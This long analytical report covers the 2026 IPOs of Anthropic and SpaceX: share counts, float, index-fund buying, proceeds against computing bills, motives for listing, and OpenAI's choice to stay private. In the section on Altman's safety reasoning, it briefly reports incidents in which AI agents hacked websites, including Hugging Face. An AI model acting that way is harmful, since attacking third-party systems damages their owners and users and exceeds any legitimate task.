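The percentage of Anthropic sold in its IPO depends on which shares are counted. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Sets a $70 to $78 Price Range* (2026) puts the company's total at 13.09bn shares, based on the filing that offered 825m for sale. The 155m shares Anthropic later added to the offer bring the total to about 13.24bn. The 980m shares in the basic offer were therefore about 7.4% of the company, which was worth $1.1trn at the IPO price.

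The better-known valuation of $1.5trn is "fully diluted", according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026), meaning it also counts shares that don't exist yet, such as those employees can claim later. On that basis, Anthropic sold only 5.4% of the company. Adding the employee shares listed in the filing to the existing shares would give a valuation of about $1.3trn, so they explain only part of the difference.

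Comparing the two companies' reported values directly is misleading because they are based on different share counts. SpaceX's $2.1trn after its first day of trading includes only existing shares, while Anthropic's $1.75trn is fully diluted. Based on existing shares alone, Anthropic's value is about $1.3trn.

SpaceX's existing shares include 1.3bn restricted shares, worth $176bn at the IPO price, that Musk can already vote but may never fully own. He can keep them only if SpaceX meets targets for its market value and completes certain ambitious projects. For 1bn of the shares, the project is a colony on Mars with at least a million inhabitants.

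SpaceX and Anthropic raised $180bn, including the greenshoes. If both had sold 15% of their existing shares at their IPO prices, they would have raised about $430bn, almost exactly Tunguz's total, even without OpenAI. Small offerings kept the sum manageable, but it was still more than all listings had ever raised in a year. Gandel, in *Market IPO launchpad can accomodate 5 SpaceXes*, put that record at $119bn, set in 2021.

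PitchBook (2026), a data company, expected SpaceX to raise $50bn–75bn and OpenAI and Anthropic to raise another $50bn between them. It said the total would roughly match what American companies backed by venture capital had raised in IPOs over the past decade. SpaceX and Anthropic alone raised well over $125bn, the top of that estimate, and both companies' shares rose on the first day of trading.

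This is good evidence that public investors had enough money to invest in the AI companies, but not that they could have bought 15% of each, or that OpenAI could have sold as much stock immediately afterwards.

### Why a small float matters

A company's free float is the shares that the public can trade. After an IPO, the float is often little more than the shares the company has just sold, because the lock-up stops most other owners from selling.

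A small float can push up the share price. Suppose a company has 1,000 shares and sells 50. If 60 investors each want one share and would pay $100, some will have to offer more to get one. The price may rise to $120, which values the whole company at $120,000. If the owners of the other 950 shares could sell too, many would probably accept $100 or less. The $120 price reflects what the most eager buyers will pay for the few shares available, and it may fall when more shares go on sale.

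A small float can also make the price less stable, because a modest number of orders can use up the available shares. Anthropic's reported valuation reached $2.01trn on its first morning and ended the day at about $1.75trn, a fall of roughly $260bn, which was more than twice the value of all the shares sold in the IPO. Some of this movement would have happened with a larger float, since investors disagreed widely about how profitable Anthropic would become.

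The end of the lock-up increases the float and usually adds sellers. Companies can soften the effect by releasing shares in stages. SpaceX reserved 5% of its offering for employees and others chosen by its executives, and it didn't apply a lock-up to shares they bought that way.

### Why index funds have to buy

An index is a list of companies with a rule for how much each one counts. The Nasdaq-100, for example, contains 100 of the largest non-financial companies on the Nasdaq exchange. An index fund is designed to earn the same return as its index, so it holds shares of the companies on the list in the same proportions. When a company joins the index, the fund has to buy its shares, whatever the manager thinks of the price.

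Newly listed companies have often had to wait months to join a major index. Nasdaq introduced a "fast-entry" rule that lets a large enough company join the Nasdaq-100 after 15 trading days. Morningstar expected SpaceX to qualify, which meant it could join in early July. Anthropic's fifteenth trading day is 10 December 2026. Neither company had joined the S&P 500 by the time Anthropic listed.

The effect depends on how the index treats a small float. Suppose index funds own 10% of every company in an index, and a company worth $1trn joins with only $50bn of shares available to trade. If the index counts the company's full value, the funds need $100bn of its shares, twice the amount available. If the index counts only the float, they need $5bn. Many large indexes count only the float, which avoids most of the problem. As the lock-up ends and the float grows, the funds have to buy more, which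 helps absorb the shares insiders sell.

Index funds keep little spare cash, so they pay for the new shares by selling some of each of their other holdings. Tunguz warned that this could start a chain reaction. Funds would sell shares in the largest technology companies to buy the new ones, and traders who follow price trends would then sell the same shares and push their prices down further. He put the total in index funds at $20trn, but only the funds that track a particular index have to buy when a company joins it, so the forced purchases at any one time are much smaller.

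The index funds usually buy from other shareholders, but if their demand supports the share price, the company can raise more from each new share it sells later. Some of the effect may come before the funds buy, since other investors know about the required purchases and can buy ahead of them.

Faster entry has a clear disadvantage for savers because their funds have to buy after only a few weeks of trading, when the lock-up may still keep most shares off the market and the price may be unusually high.

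### The money from the sale and the access to more

Mowshowitz (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that before the IPO, Anthropic still held $131bn of the $141bn it had raised. The IPO and the private sale added $117.6bn before fees, so the company probably ended November with close to $250bn.

The computing commitments in Anthropic's September draft averaged about $52bn a year, so the money from the largest IPO in history and the private sale would pay for a little over two years. Its later commitments rise to about $117bn a year from October 2027, and at that rate the same money would pay for only one year.

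Customers will pay much of the bill, though, so the money will go further. If Anthropic's revenue had stayed at its third-quarter level, it would have needed about $128bn of new funding by the end of 2030. The November sales raised more than nine-tenths of that while investors were still enthusiastic, which gave Anthropic very good protection against a slowdown on its existing contracts.

Anthropic will probably sign more contracts, however, so access to later funding matters. Alphabet, which is already listed, planned to raise $30bn in 2026 through public offerings of shares and related securities, the Miami Herald reported. It also planned an "at-the-market" programme of up to $40bn, in which a company gradually sells new shares on the exchange at the current price. A programme like this lets a company raise money without negotiating a new round each time, though Anthropic couldn't count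 on the same demand from investors, because Alphabet is hugely profitable.

A company normally has to report publicly for a year before it can use the SEC's shorter form to sell more shares. Anthropic would reach that point in late 2027, about when its yearly computing bill is due to jump. Until then it can still raise money, but a public share sale would require another full prospectus.

The new shareholders' money can also help Anthropic borrow, because shareholders would take losses before lenders did. If lenders matched the $117.6bn dollar for dollar, Anthropic would have about $235bn to spend. For a company with an operating loss, lenders may want more equity than that behind each dollar they lend, or a guarantee from a supplier, as in the Broadcom deal.

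SpaceX can pay for acquisitions with its shares. Its prospectus described an option to buy Cursor, the AI coding company, for about 444m shares, worth $60bn at the IPO price. The price equals 80% of what SpaceX raised in its basic offer, and paying it in shares would use none of the cash SpaceX needs for data centres. A private company can also pay in shares, but the seller has to trust a negotiated valuation and may wait years to sell the shares.

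The June sale itself mattered more to SpaceX than this later access, because the company had less than six months of cash at its recent rate of spending and reportedly had a large loan to repay. Anthropic could pay the next year's computing bill without an IPO, so for it the later access probably matters more than the initial sale. The stock market gives it many more possible buyers for its next sale than its private rounds had.

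Being able to sell more shares will help Anthropic least if its growth disappoints. To raise $50bn at the IPO price of $83, it would have to issue about 600m new shares. If the price halved, it would have to issue about 1.2bn, giving up about twice as much of the company for the same computing. The cash raised in November is therefore more valuable than its size suggests, because Anthropic keeps it even if the share price falls.

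## Reasons for listing other than the computing bill

Anthropic could have paid its computing bill for another year without an IPO. It had positive cash flow of $3.9bn in the first half of 2026, according to Mowshowitz. An immediate shortage of cash therefore can't explain why it listed in November rather than a year or two later.

The companies said little about why they chose to list. When Anthropic announced its draft filing in June, it wrote that the filing gave it "the option to go public" and that the IPO would depend on market conditions. SpaceX listed what it would spend the money on, but that doesn't explain why it chose the stock market over another private round. Reporters, analysts and economists suggested most of the other motives.

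### The race to list first

If investors will put only so much money into AI shares, the first developer to list may get most of it. In January, *A reported OpenAI IPO later this year may test investor tolerance* (Nolan, 2026) cited a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI was considering listing before the end of the year, partly to get ahead of Anthropic. At that point, people who wanted to invest in AI mostly had to buy shares in companies such as Alphabet and Microsoft, which also have large older businesses. Nolan suggested that OpenAI could capture most of the pent-up demand, especially from individuals, if it listed first. OpenAI also had a reason to avoid direct comparison with Anthropic, which had told investors that it might break even in 2028, two years before OpenAI.

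By April, Axios was reporting that Anthropic and OpenAI each hoped to go public before the other. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026) said Anthropic's June filing could put it ahead of OpenAI. These are reporters' accounts, and neither company gave the race as its reason for listing.

A listing might also hurt competitors directly. *The New Game in Town* (Hsu, Reed and Rocholl, 2010) found that the share prices of listed American companies fell when another company in their industry completed an IPO and rose when one withdrew its IPO. The listed companies' operating results also got worse after successful IPOs. The researchers attributed this to the newcomer's fresh money, the endorsement it gets from its banks, and its technical knowledge.

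But companies often go public while their industry is changing, and that change could hurt older competitors even if nobody listed. *Why Does an IPO Affect Rival Firms?* (Spiegel and Tookes, 2020) uses a model of competition within an industry to separate the effects of an IPO from those of industry trends. It found that industry trends accounted for most of the changes in rivals' performance, though some IPOs gave the company that listed an advantage.

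China provides a cleaner test because its regulators have sometimes suspended all new listings, delaying IPOs for reasons that have little to do with the companies themselves. *Competitive Effects of IPOs* (2021) compared listed companies by how much of the queue of postponed IPOs came from their own industry, and by how closely their shares had moved with those of similar companies. Companies whose shares resembled those in the queue appeared to benefit when listings stopped, which supports the idea that similar shares compete for the same investors. More profitable companies were less sensitive to competition from the queue, which suggests that OpenAI had more reason to worry about Anthropic's IPO than Anthropic had to worry about OpenAI's.

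These studies measure what happens to companies that are already listed. Chemmanur and He (2008), in *IPO Waves, Product Market Competition, and the Going Public Decision*, asked what two private competitors should do. In their model, going public is costly but makes capital cheaper and lets a company take customers from a competitor that stays private. A simplified example shows why a company might list even if it doesn't need the money. Suppose two companies each earn $10bn while both are private. Listing costs $1bn and takes $3bn of profit from a private competitor, but nothing from a listed one. One company's profit is then:

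| | Competitor stays private | Competitor lists |
|---|---|---|
| **Company stays private** | $10bn | $7bn |
| **Company lists** | $12bn | $9bn |

Each company earns $2bn more by listing, whatever its competitor does. Both therefore list and earn $9bn each, although they would have earned $10bn if both had stayed private.

The full model also includes a possible boom in the industry. A company that lists before it knows whether the boom will come has more time to win customers, but it may have paid the cost of listing for nothing. Chemmanur and He don't assume a particular way that listing wins customers, but they suggest greater credibility, better recruitment and acquisitions paid for in shares.

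They tested the model's predictions on 6,647 IPOs. Companies that listed close in time to eight others in their industry later earned a return on assets 1.1 percentage points lower than companies that listed close to only one. The average return was 5%, so this is a large difference. Within a wave of IPOs, the first 25% of companies to list earned 2.3 percentage points more than the last 25%. But better companies may be ready to list sooner, so this isn't good evidence that going first made them more profitable. Companies that listed in a wave also tended to keep more cash afterwards, as Anthropic did.

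Drug developers are a closer comparison to the AI companies. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are Companies More Likely to Go Public If Their Competitors Do?* (2021), a drug developer is more likely to start or speed up its own IPO after a competitor goes public. The effect came mainly from companies developing drugs for the same type of disease, rather than from companies already selling competing products. OpenAI and Anthropic compete in both research and products, but their research competition is unusually intense.

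Listing might also make a company a more dangerous competitor. Chod and Lyandres (2011), in *Strategic IPOs and product market competition*, argue that shareholders in listed companies can spread their money across many investments and so tolerate more variable profits. This lets the company take bigger risks than a private competitor whose owners have most of their wealth in that one business. The argument is less convincing for SpaceX and Anthropic, because their founders kept control of most shareholder votes.

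The events of 2026 only modestly support the idea that developers were racing to list first. SpaceX went first and raised $86bn, yet five months later Anthropic sold more shares than it had planned, at a higher price. SpaceX is mostly a space company, though, so it may not have satisfied much of the demand for AI shares. OpenAI is a better test. It had to cut the target for its autumn private round, which fits the theory if investors were saving their money for Anthropic, but they may just have had doubts about OpenAI. OpenAI also gave up on a 2026 listing in September while Anthropic was pressing ahead, which is hard to explain if OpenAI thought listing second would be very damaging.

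Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) argued in June that it would matter little whether Anthropic or OpenAI listed first, because investors already knew both companies well and OpenAI would probably publish its own prospectus before Anthropic set its price. OpenAI did not publish in time, so the investors who bought Anthropic's shares couldn't compare the two prospectuses.

### Letting employees and early investors sell

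Employees and early investors sold very little in the IPOs themselves, but this is only weak evidence that cashing out wasn't the main motive, because lock-ups restricted their sales. *SpaceX races toward Musk's $1 trillion dream* (Condon, 2026) reported that SpaceX insiders could start selling in August. If Anthropic's lock-up lasts the usual six months or so, most of its shareholders will have to wait until about May 2027.

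Tender offers had already let employees sell some shares, but these sales get harder to arrange as a company's valuation rises. If employees own 10% of a company and want to sell a tenth of their shares every year, the company has to find buyers for $500m of shares a year at a valuation of $50bn, and $10bn a year at $1trn. The investors other than cloud companies in Anthropic's May round put in about $1.6bn each on average, so buying the employees' shares at the higher valuation would take about six more investments of that size every year.

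Early investors may want to sell even more. Fortune reported that Jane Street, a trading firm, was poised to gain $35bn on Anthropic shares it had bought from the bankruptcy of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange. That is more than half of what Anthropic raised in its May round. Few private investors could buy a holding that large, but on a stock exchange Jane Street could sell it gradually to thousands of investors.

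The company needs some of the investors who buy employees' shares in tender offers to buy its new shares too. An investor who spends $1bn on employees' shares has $1bn less for a private round that would pay for chips. On a stock exchange, employees can sell to people who would never have taken part in the private round. Listing so that employees can sell is therefore partly about capital, since it leaves more private money for the company.

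Nolan suggested that an approaching IPO could also help OpenAI keep its staff, because few people would want to leave just before they could sell their shares. It could attract recruits who hoped to sell shares too. These benefits may not last. Someone who joins after the IPO can't expect the same jump in share value, and employees who have sold enough shares may no longer need the job. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO* also mentioned that employees could sell shares they had earned. Neither article shows that employees pushed for a listing.

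### Paying for acquisitions with shares

A company's owners are more willing to accept a buyer's shares as payment if those shares trade on a stock exchange. If this was an important motive for listing, large acquisitions should follow soon after the IPO.

On 16 June, four days after its shares began trading, SpaceX signed a binding agreement to buy Anysphere, the maker of Cursor, for $60bn in shares, according to Dina (2026), in *SpaceX makes its $60bn Cursor takeover official*. The deal had begun in April, when the two companies agreed to develop AI tools together, with SpaceX providing computing and Cursor contributing staff, data and software. SpaceX could then either buy Cursor for $60bn later in the year or pay $10bn for the joint work, according to Crowdfund Insider's *SpaceX Completes Acquisition of Cursor, Advancing AI Compute Strategy*.

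The prospectus divided that $10bn into a $1.5bn break-up fee and an $8.5bn deferred fee for services, according to The Decoder's *SpaceX IPO filing shows billions in AI losses*. The prospectus also tied the purchase to the IPO, with completion due within 30 days. SpaceX took about two months, completing the deal on 14 August.

The agreement fixed the value of the deal at $60bn, but the number of shares depended on SpaceX's average share price over the seven trading days before completion. SpaceX's existing shareholders therefore bore the risk of a fall in the price. When SpaceX signed the agreement, its shares were more than 56% above the IPO price, according to TechSpot's *SpaceX acquires AI coding startup Cursor for $60 billion*. At about $211 each, $60bn would have required around 285m shares.

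By completion, the Cursor deal required many more shares. Nordqvist (2026), in *SpaceX completes all-stock Cursor acquisition at $60 billion implied value*, reported that SpaceX allocated 391m shares, about 3% of the company, to Cursor's shareholders and to staff whose awards had vested. SpaceX also took over unvested awards and options that could add up to 73.5m shares later. These numbers imply a SpaceX share price of roughly $130–155, depending on how many of the later shares the $60bn covers. Most of the gain since the IPO had therefore disappeared, and SpaceX had to provide more than 100m extra shares as a result. Paying in shares is convenient, but it becomes expensive for the buyer if the share price falls before the deal closes.

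SpaceX paid for Cursor in shares, which let it keep $60bn of cash, enough for almost a year of AI investment at the second quarter's rate of $15.8bn. The purchase was also partly about computing. Cursor said that a shortage of computing had limited the development of its own models, while SpaceX had large data centres but a weak coding product. Nordqvist calculated that the price was about 23 times Cursor's annualised revenue of $2.6bn.

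This motive is convincing for SpaceX, since the company planned the Cursor purchase before the IPO and tied the two together. But SpaceX was talking to bankers about listing four months before the Cursor agreement, so the purchase probably wasn't its original reason. Companies can also pay for very large deals with private shares, as SpaceX did when it bought xAI, though that merger was easier to arrange because Musk controlled both companies.

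There is much less evidence that acquisitions were a reason for Anthropic and OpenAI to list. Their acquisitions in early April cost hundreds of millions of dollars, not tens of billions. Anthropic may well use its shares for a large purchase later, but it had announced nothing like the Cursor deal when it listed.

### Selling when prices are high

Owners of a private company can choose when to sell part of it, and they prefer to sell when investors are optimistic. IPOs should therefore follow a period of high valuations, even if the companies have no new use for the money.

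Pagano, Panetta and Zingales (1998) tested this in *Why Do Companies Go Public?* with a large database of private firms in Italy. They compared the accounts of firms that went public, before and after their IPOs, with those of firms that stayed private. Larger firms were more likely to list, as were firms in industries with a high market-to-book ratio. This ratio compares what investors will pay for a company's shares with the value of its net assets in the accounts. A high ratio can mean that investors are too optimistic or that the industry has good investments ahead of it.

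Pagano and colleagues found that the firms appeared to list to rebalance their accounts after a period of high investment and growth. A firm might have borrowed heavily to build a factory, for example, and then sold shares to reduce the debt. If the firms had listed mainly because they had good investments ahead, they should have invested more afterwards, but they did not.

Buyers can be right to pay high prices for newly listed shares. In *Rational IPO Waves*, Pástor and Veronesi treat a private company as holding an option to list, which it can use now or save for later. It makes sense to list when expected profits rise across the economy or when investors accept lower returns. They found that waves of IPOs tended to follow high stock-market returns and come before low ones, as their model predicts.

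The Italian result applies only partly to AI developers, and it does not show that they didn't need the money for future investment. *Why European firms go public?* reports that the result is based on 69 firms. None of them faced anything like these computing bills, and most had finished investing when they listed, whereas SpaceX and Anthropic were investing faster than ever. SpaceX's AI capital expenditure doubled from $7.7bn in the first quarter to $15.8bn in the second, and Anthropic had signed contracts that run into the 2040s.

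SpaceX's IPO does fit the Italian pattern in one respect, because the company reportedly had to use the proceeds to repay a $20bn bridge loan that covered past investment.

Anthropic's timing also looks favourable. It filed its draft days after private investors valued it at $965bn, and it increased its offering when demand was high. But the offering price was about the same multiple of revenue as in May, so there is little sign that it was taking advantage of unusually generous public investors. Its growth had also slowed in the third quarter, and owners who cared only about the price might have waited to see whether growth recovered.

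Anthropic's yearly commitments jump in late 2027, and its shares could be worth much less by then. A sensible finance chief would therefore sell shares in 2026 whether the main worry was meeting those commitments or a fall in the share price.

### Standing with customers, lenders and governments

A large business may hesitate to build its systems around an AI supplier whose accounts it can't see. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* argued that going public would impose the financial discipline that Anthropic's business customers wanted. If large businesses had been holding back for this reason, Anthropic should have struggled to win them as customers while it was private.

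Anthropic didn't need a listing to attract large customers. Its IPO website reported more than 11,900 customers that had each brought in at least $100,000 over the previous 12 months, over 12 times as many as a year earlier. Its video for investors included chapters on the drug company Bristol Myers Squibb, the consultancy Accenture and the insurer AIG. All of these customers had signed up before the IPO, though a listing may help Anthropic keep large customers or persuade them to sign longer contracts.

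There is more evidence that listing improves a company's standing with lenders. Pagano and colleagues found that Italian firms paid less for credit after they listed, and one likely reason is that published accounts make a borrower easier to assess. Anthropic listed too recently to tell whether the same will happen to it. In its June chip lease, the lenders without Broadcom's guarantee charged 8.5%. If Anthropic can soon borrow for less than that without a guarantee, the IPO will probably be part of the reason. But cheaper borrowing would mostly help it pay for computing, so this is hardly a separate motive.

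Whether listing helps a company deal with governments is more speculative. A company with millions of small shareholders might find politicians more sympathetic, and published accounts might reassure officials who buy its services. But SpaceX became a major government contractor while it was private, and xAI won its Pentagon contract before the merger.

### Which motives can be separated from the need for capital

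Insiders' wish to sell their shares is the easiest motive to separate from the computing bill, because the money from those sales goes to them instead of the company. Their later sales will show how much they wanted to sell, but even very large sales wouldn't prove that the company went public for that reason.

Acquisitions can also be distinguished from the computing bill as a reason for listing, because the company gives its new shares to the sellers instead of selling them for cash. SpaceX did have this additional motive, but it appeared after the company had started planning its IPO. Standing with customers would also be a distinct reason if large customers had refused to buy from a private company, but they were already buying.

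Rivalry and timing are much harder to separate from the need for capital. Developers want to list before their competitors partly to get first claim on money for chips, and selling shares at a high price lets them buy more computing per share. The clearest test would be a developer that listed with no large bills ahead of it, but none of the three companies was in that position. Their executives may not have separated the motives either. The finance chiefs surveyed for *Why European firms go public?* wanted several benefits from a listing at once, and no single theory explained their decisions.

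## OpenAI's decision not to list in 2026

OpenAI filed for an IPO in June, but by September it had ruled out listing in 2026 and was asking private investors for money again. If any AI developer had "little choice" but to go public, as The Economist put it in March, it should have been OpenAI, which lost more money than Anthropic and planned to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on computing by 2030.

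### How the date slipped

At the start of 2026, some bankers expected OpenAI to run short of money within the year. IFR's *OpenAI faces financial crunch point* (2026) reported an estimated gap of $20bn, as bills from Nvidia, Oracle and the data-centre company CoreWeave came due. The estimate came from investment banks pitching for OpenAI's business, which stood to gain if the company needed to raise money. Two months later OpenAI closed its $122bn private round, about six times the estimated gap.

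OpenAI's executives seem to have disagreed about when to list. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI IPO Delay To 2027*, Altman was pushing for 2026 while Sarah Friar, the chief financial officer, preferred 2027. Another year would give OpenAI time to bring its revenue closer to its spending commitments and prepare to report as a public company. Musk's lawsuit asking a court to undo OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit business might also be resolved by then.

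In May 2026, outside analysts at PitchBook also already considered a listing that year out of reach and expected one in mid-to-late 2027, according to Crowdfund Insider's *OpenAI Faces Mounting Pressure as Its IPO Timeline Slips Further* (2026). PitchBook thought public investors would want several more quarters of steady results before believing that OpenAI's infrastructure deals would eventually produce cash.

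OpenAI filed its draft prospectus on 8 June. On 25 June, The New York Times reported that the company's advisers had offered Altman a choice between listing in 2026 at a valuation below $1trn and waiting until 2027 to try for the full trillion (PitchBook, 2026). Altman told them that any cut to the target was a "nonstarter", Quartz (2026) reported. The Decoder concluded from the Times report that Altman's target valuation was the main reason for the delay.

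Both articles compared Altman's $1tn target with the $730bn valuation that excludes the cash raised in the spring round, which makes the target look more ambitious than it was. The target was about 17% above the $852bn valuation, including that cash, at which private investors had just bought shares.

The advisers were also worried about SpaceX, whose shares had fallen from above $200 to $153 in the two weeks since its IPO. But $153 was still 13% above the IPO price, so the fall was a better reason to expect an unstable share price than to doubt that a large AI company could sell its shares.

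*OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* (Dina, 2026) reports that OpenAI had not yet set a date or held any investor meetings. Some investors had been counting on a listing soon. Shares in SoftBank, which expected to hold about $65bn of OpenAI by October, fell by as much as 13% on news of the possible delay.

### Altman's safety reason

Altman gave a different explanation in an interview that Fortune published on 12 September. He said that it would be unwise to go public at that time, "given everything happening with safety", and that OpenAI felt no pressure to do so.

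*Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* (Ma, 2026) describes a series of incidents in which AI agents hacked websites, including Hugging Face, where developers share AI models. That week, a researcher resigned from Anthropic and accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of developing AI irresponsibly. Altman said OpenAI had discussed pausing when its models reached new levels of capability, and that companies and governments needed to work together on safety. He was "happy to be able to do that as a private company", according to *OpenAI delaying IPO amid AI safety concerns, Sam Altman says* (Berkowitz and Phifer, 2026).

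He also explained why being private might help. OpenAI, whose governance is split between a non-profit and a for-profit company, had to be able to make decisions that were not obviously good for its shareholders. Suppose it finishes a model that would bring in $10bn of sales but holds it back for six months of safety tests. A private company has to explain this to a limited number of investors, most of whom can't easily sell. A listed company's share price might fall the same day, and the value of its employees' shares would fall with it. The difference is limited, because a private company that gives up $10bn of sales will also find it harder to raise its next funding round.

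Safety is unlikely to have been the original reason, because OpenAI was reportedly leaning towards listing in 2027 in June, more than two months before the interview, and reports at the time were about price and market conditions. Anthropic faced many of the same concerns. Amodei called for slower AI development on the day the interview came out, but Anthropic still listed ten weeks later.

Safety concerns may have turned a likely delay into a definite one. An autumn IPO would have meant pitching investors during a public argument about whether OpenAI's products were dangerous. Garfinkle thought the fears were valid but wondered whether Altman found them easier to talk about than the company's present problems.

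A decision that cost OpenAI a lot of money for the sake of safety would be better evidence for Altman's explanation. The company kept releasing models in the autumn, including GPT-6 Cyber, for security research, and GPT-6.2. These releases don't show that it neglected safety, but they make it harder to identify anything OpenAI did as a private company that it couldn't have done as a listed one.

### The results investors were looking at

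OpenAI doesn't publish its accounts, so most of what outsiders know about its finances comes from leaks. The writer Ed Zitron made its audited 2025 results public in June, the month OpenAI filed, and the Financial Times verified them. Cape Fear Advisors summarised the main figures as revenue of $13.07bn, costs of $34bn, an operating loss of $20.92bn and a net loss of $60.4bn.

The net loss is the least useful of these figures for judging how much cash OpenAI needed. Almost $40bn of it came from outside the company's operations, mainly from changes in the value of convertible notes and preferred shares. When a company's valuation rises, the shares it has promised to investors become more valuable, and it can record the increase as a cost even though it spends no cash. OpenAI's rising valuation therefore added to its net loss.

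Even OpenAI's operating loss was much larger than its cash burn, which was $8bn in 2025 according to *OpenAI 今年现金消耗预计达 450 亿美元* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by the American technology publication The Information. Paying staff in shares, for example, adds to a company's operating loss but uses no cash.

Microsoft, which owns part of OpenAI, received about 81% of what the company spent directly on serving customers and around half of what it spent overall. Microsoft and SoftBank, another shareholder, together provided about 9% of OpenAI's revenue. OpenAI therefore depended on its investors much more as suppliers than as customers.

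OpenAI's losses grew in 2026, though more slowly than its revenue. *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says 'enterprise run rate doubled'* (Dina, 2026) reports that the Financial Times put the company's third-quarter operating loss at about $13.5bn, including share-based pay, on revenue of $10bn. OpenAI therefore lost about $1.35 per dollar of revenue, down from $1.60 in 2025. Anthropic lost only about three cents per dollar in the third quarter.

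Cash burn worsened more sharply. In February OpenAI had expected to burn $25bn in 2026. By December it expected to burn $45bn, and another $40bn in 2027, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026). The main causes included computing contracts and work on OpenAI's own chip and a consumer device. The new forecast for 2026 was more than three times the $14bn that Rolfes had reported. At that rate, the $47bn that OpenAI had probably received from its spring round by the end of March would have lasted about a year.

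OpenAI's annualised revenue was also a problem for investors. *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble* (Landymore, 2026) reported that in September the company told them the figure would be about $50bn, nearly $20bn less than it had indicated a month earlier. *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) explained that the calculation combines income from current subscriptions with a projection of how much customers will use OpenAI's products over a year. The projection leaves room for judgement, especially when usage is changing quickly.

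The Wall Street Journal reported in early December that the figure was roughly $50bn at the end of November. It had barely moved in two months and was about 20% below OpenAI's internal target, which implies a target of a little over $60bn. Forlini (2026) writes in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* that the Journal's report partly blamed a poor reception for GPT-6.2. OpenAI responded that its advertising business was growing fast and that annualised revenue from businesses had doubled in the third quarter.

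Two slow months are weak evidence of a lasting problem, since revenue had risen by about 50% in the quarter before. But OpenAI had told investors to expect about $105bn in revenue in 2027, three times its forecast for 2026. Reaching that would require revenue to average more than twice the November pace across the year.

### The private round that replaced the IPO

Soon after Altman ruled out a 2026 listing, OpenAI was in early talks about a private round at a valuation of $1.2trn or more, according to The Information's *OpenAI's Next Round*. OpenAI sought a valuation above $1.2trn but got less than it asked for.

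| Date in 2026 | Plan or result | Amount | Valuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Private round closed | $122bn | $852bn, including the new cash |
| June | Altman's target for an IPO | Not reported | $1trn |
| September | Target for a new private round | $30bn | At least $1.4trn |
| 6 November | First part of the round received | $11bn | $1.25trn |
| Early December | Reduced target, not yet reached | Up to $20bn | $1.25trn |

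*OpenAI's Fundraising Efforts Sputter and Stall* (Tangermann, 2026) described the shortfall on 2 November. Four days later, Bloomberg reported that the first $11bn had arrived, with up to $9bn more to follow. The Financial Times, citing six people familiar with the fundraising, reported that OpenAI was still seeking that $9bn in December and had given investors more time to commit.

*OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk* (Faisal, 2026) quotes an adviser to wealthy investors who said that none of their clients wanted to take part in the round and that there had been "lots of arm twisting" with existing investors. One adviser's clients are a small sample, but their reluctance contrasts sharply with the spring, when OpenAI raised more than $3bn from individuals through banks.

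Investors still paid about 47% more per share than in March. The $1.25trn valuation excludes the new cash, so the fair comparison is with the $852bn valuation at the end of the spring round. It was also 25% more than the $1trn Altman had wanted from an IPO, so OpenAI got a better price by waiting.

But in November OpenAI sold less than 1% of itself at that price, for $11bn, compared with about 14% in the spring. In July PitchBook had argued that a valuation as high as $1trn could last only while OpenAI didn't have to find buyers for a full offering. Raising $11bn at $1.25trn doesn't show that OpenAI could have raised $50bn at the same valuation.

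The $11bn round may have been smaller than the spring round largely because Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank had provided all but $12bn of the earlier one. OpenAI had not named the new round's investors, and *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026) listed Microsoft as a possible participant. If most of the money came from ordinary funds, they put in about as much as they had in the spring, and OpenAI lacked another investor on Amazon's scale.

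The round seems to have been slow because private investors thought OpenAI was too expensive, rather than because they had run out of money. The $1.25trn valuation was about 25 times OpenAI's annualised revenue. Buyers in Anthropic's IPO paid about 22 times annualised revenue for a company with much smaller losses, and they could sell their shares whenever they liked. At Anthropic's multiple, OpenAI would have been worth about $1.1trn, before any discount for its losses.

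OpenAI's valuation of $1.25trn was about 17% below Anthropic's $1.5trn, and an investor in both companies told the Financial Times that the two "do not deserve to be within 20 per cent of one another". PitchBook (2026) had warned in the spring that going second carried this disadvantage, because the first developer to list would set the multiple by which investors judged the other. Investors also complained that they couldn't see enough of OpenAI's finances, a problem that a public prospectus would have reduced.

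*The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race* (Pejic, 2026) argued that OpenAI was caught in a "down-round trap". A down round is a share sale at a lower price than the one before. Pejic thought an IPO would probably value OpenAI well below $1.25trn, leaving it with less cash and damaging the story that attracts investors. Two investors told the Financial Times that OpenAI might have to list at a lower valuation unless the mood improved quickly.

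A lower valuation would only slightly increase the share of the company OpenAI has to sell. To raise $50bn at a valuation of $1.25trn before the new money, it would give up 3.8% of the company. At $1trn, it would give up 4.8%. The difference of about one percentage point is a weak reason to go without money the company needs. A down round can do more damage in other ways. Employees who received shares at the higher price would find them worth less, and some early investors may have rights to extra shares if the price falls.

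Anthropic's share price also moved quickly enough to make any forecast of OpenAI's IPO valuation doubtful. The shares fell to about $82 in late November, just below the IPO price, but by 4 December they were about 45% above it. Anthropic was then worth roughly 32 times its annualised third-quarter revenue. At that multiple, OpenAI would be worth $1.6trn, well above the valuation private investors had paid in November. OpenAI's losses and flat sales would probably keep its valuation far lower, and shares in several other AI companies fell sharply on 4 December. Still, a $1trn IPO that looked out of reach for OpenAI could look feasible again within weeks.

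### How long OpenAI could wait

OpenAI had more than $130bn of cash at the end of September, according to *오픈AI, 11월 기준 연환산 매출 내부 목표보다 20% 낮아* (박, 2026), a Korean account of the Wall Street Journal's report. This is the strongest evidence that it could afford to postpone the IPO. If it burned $20bn in the last quarter of 2026, probably a high estimate, and $40bn in 2027 as planned, it would have about $70bn at the end of 2027, not counting anything raised in the autumn round.

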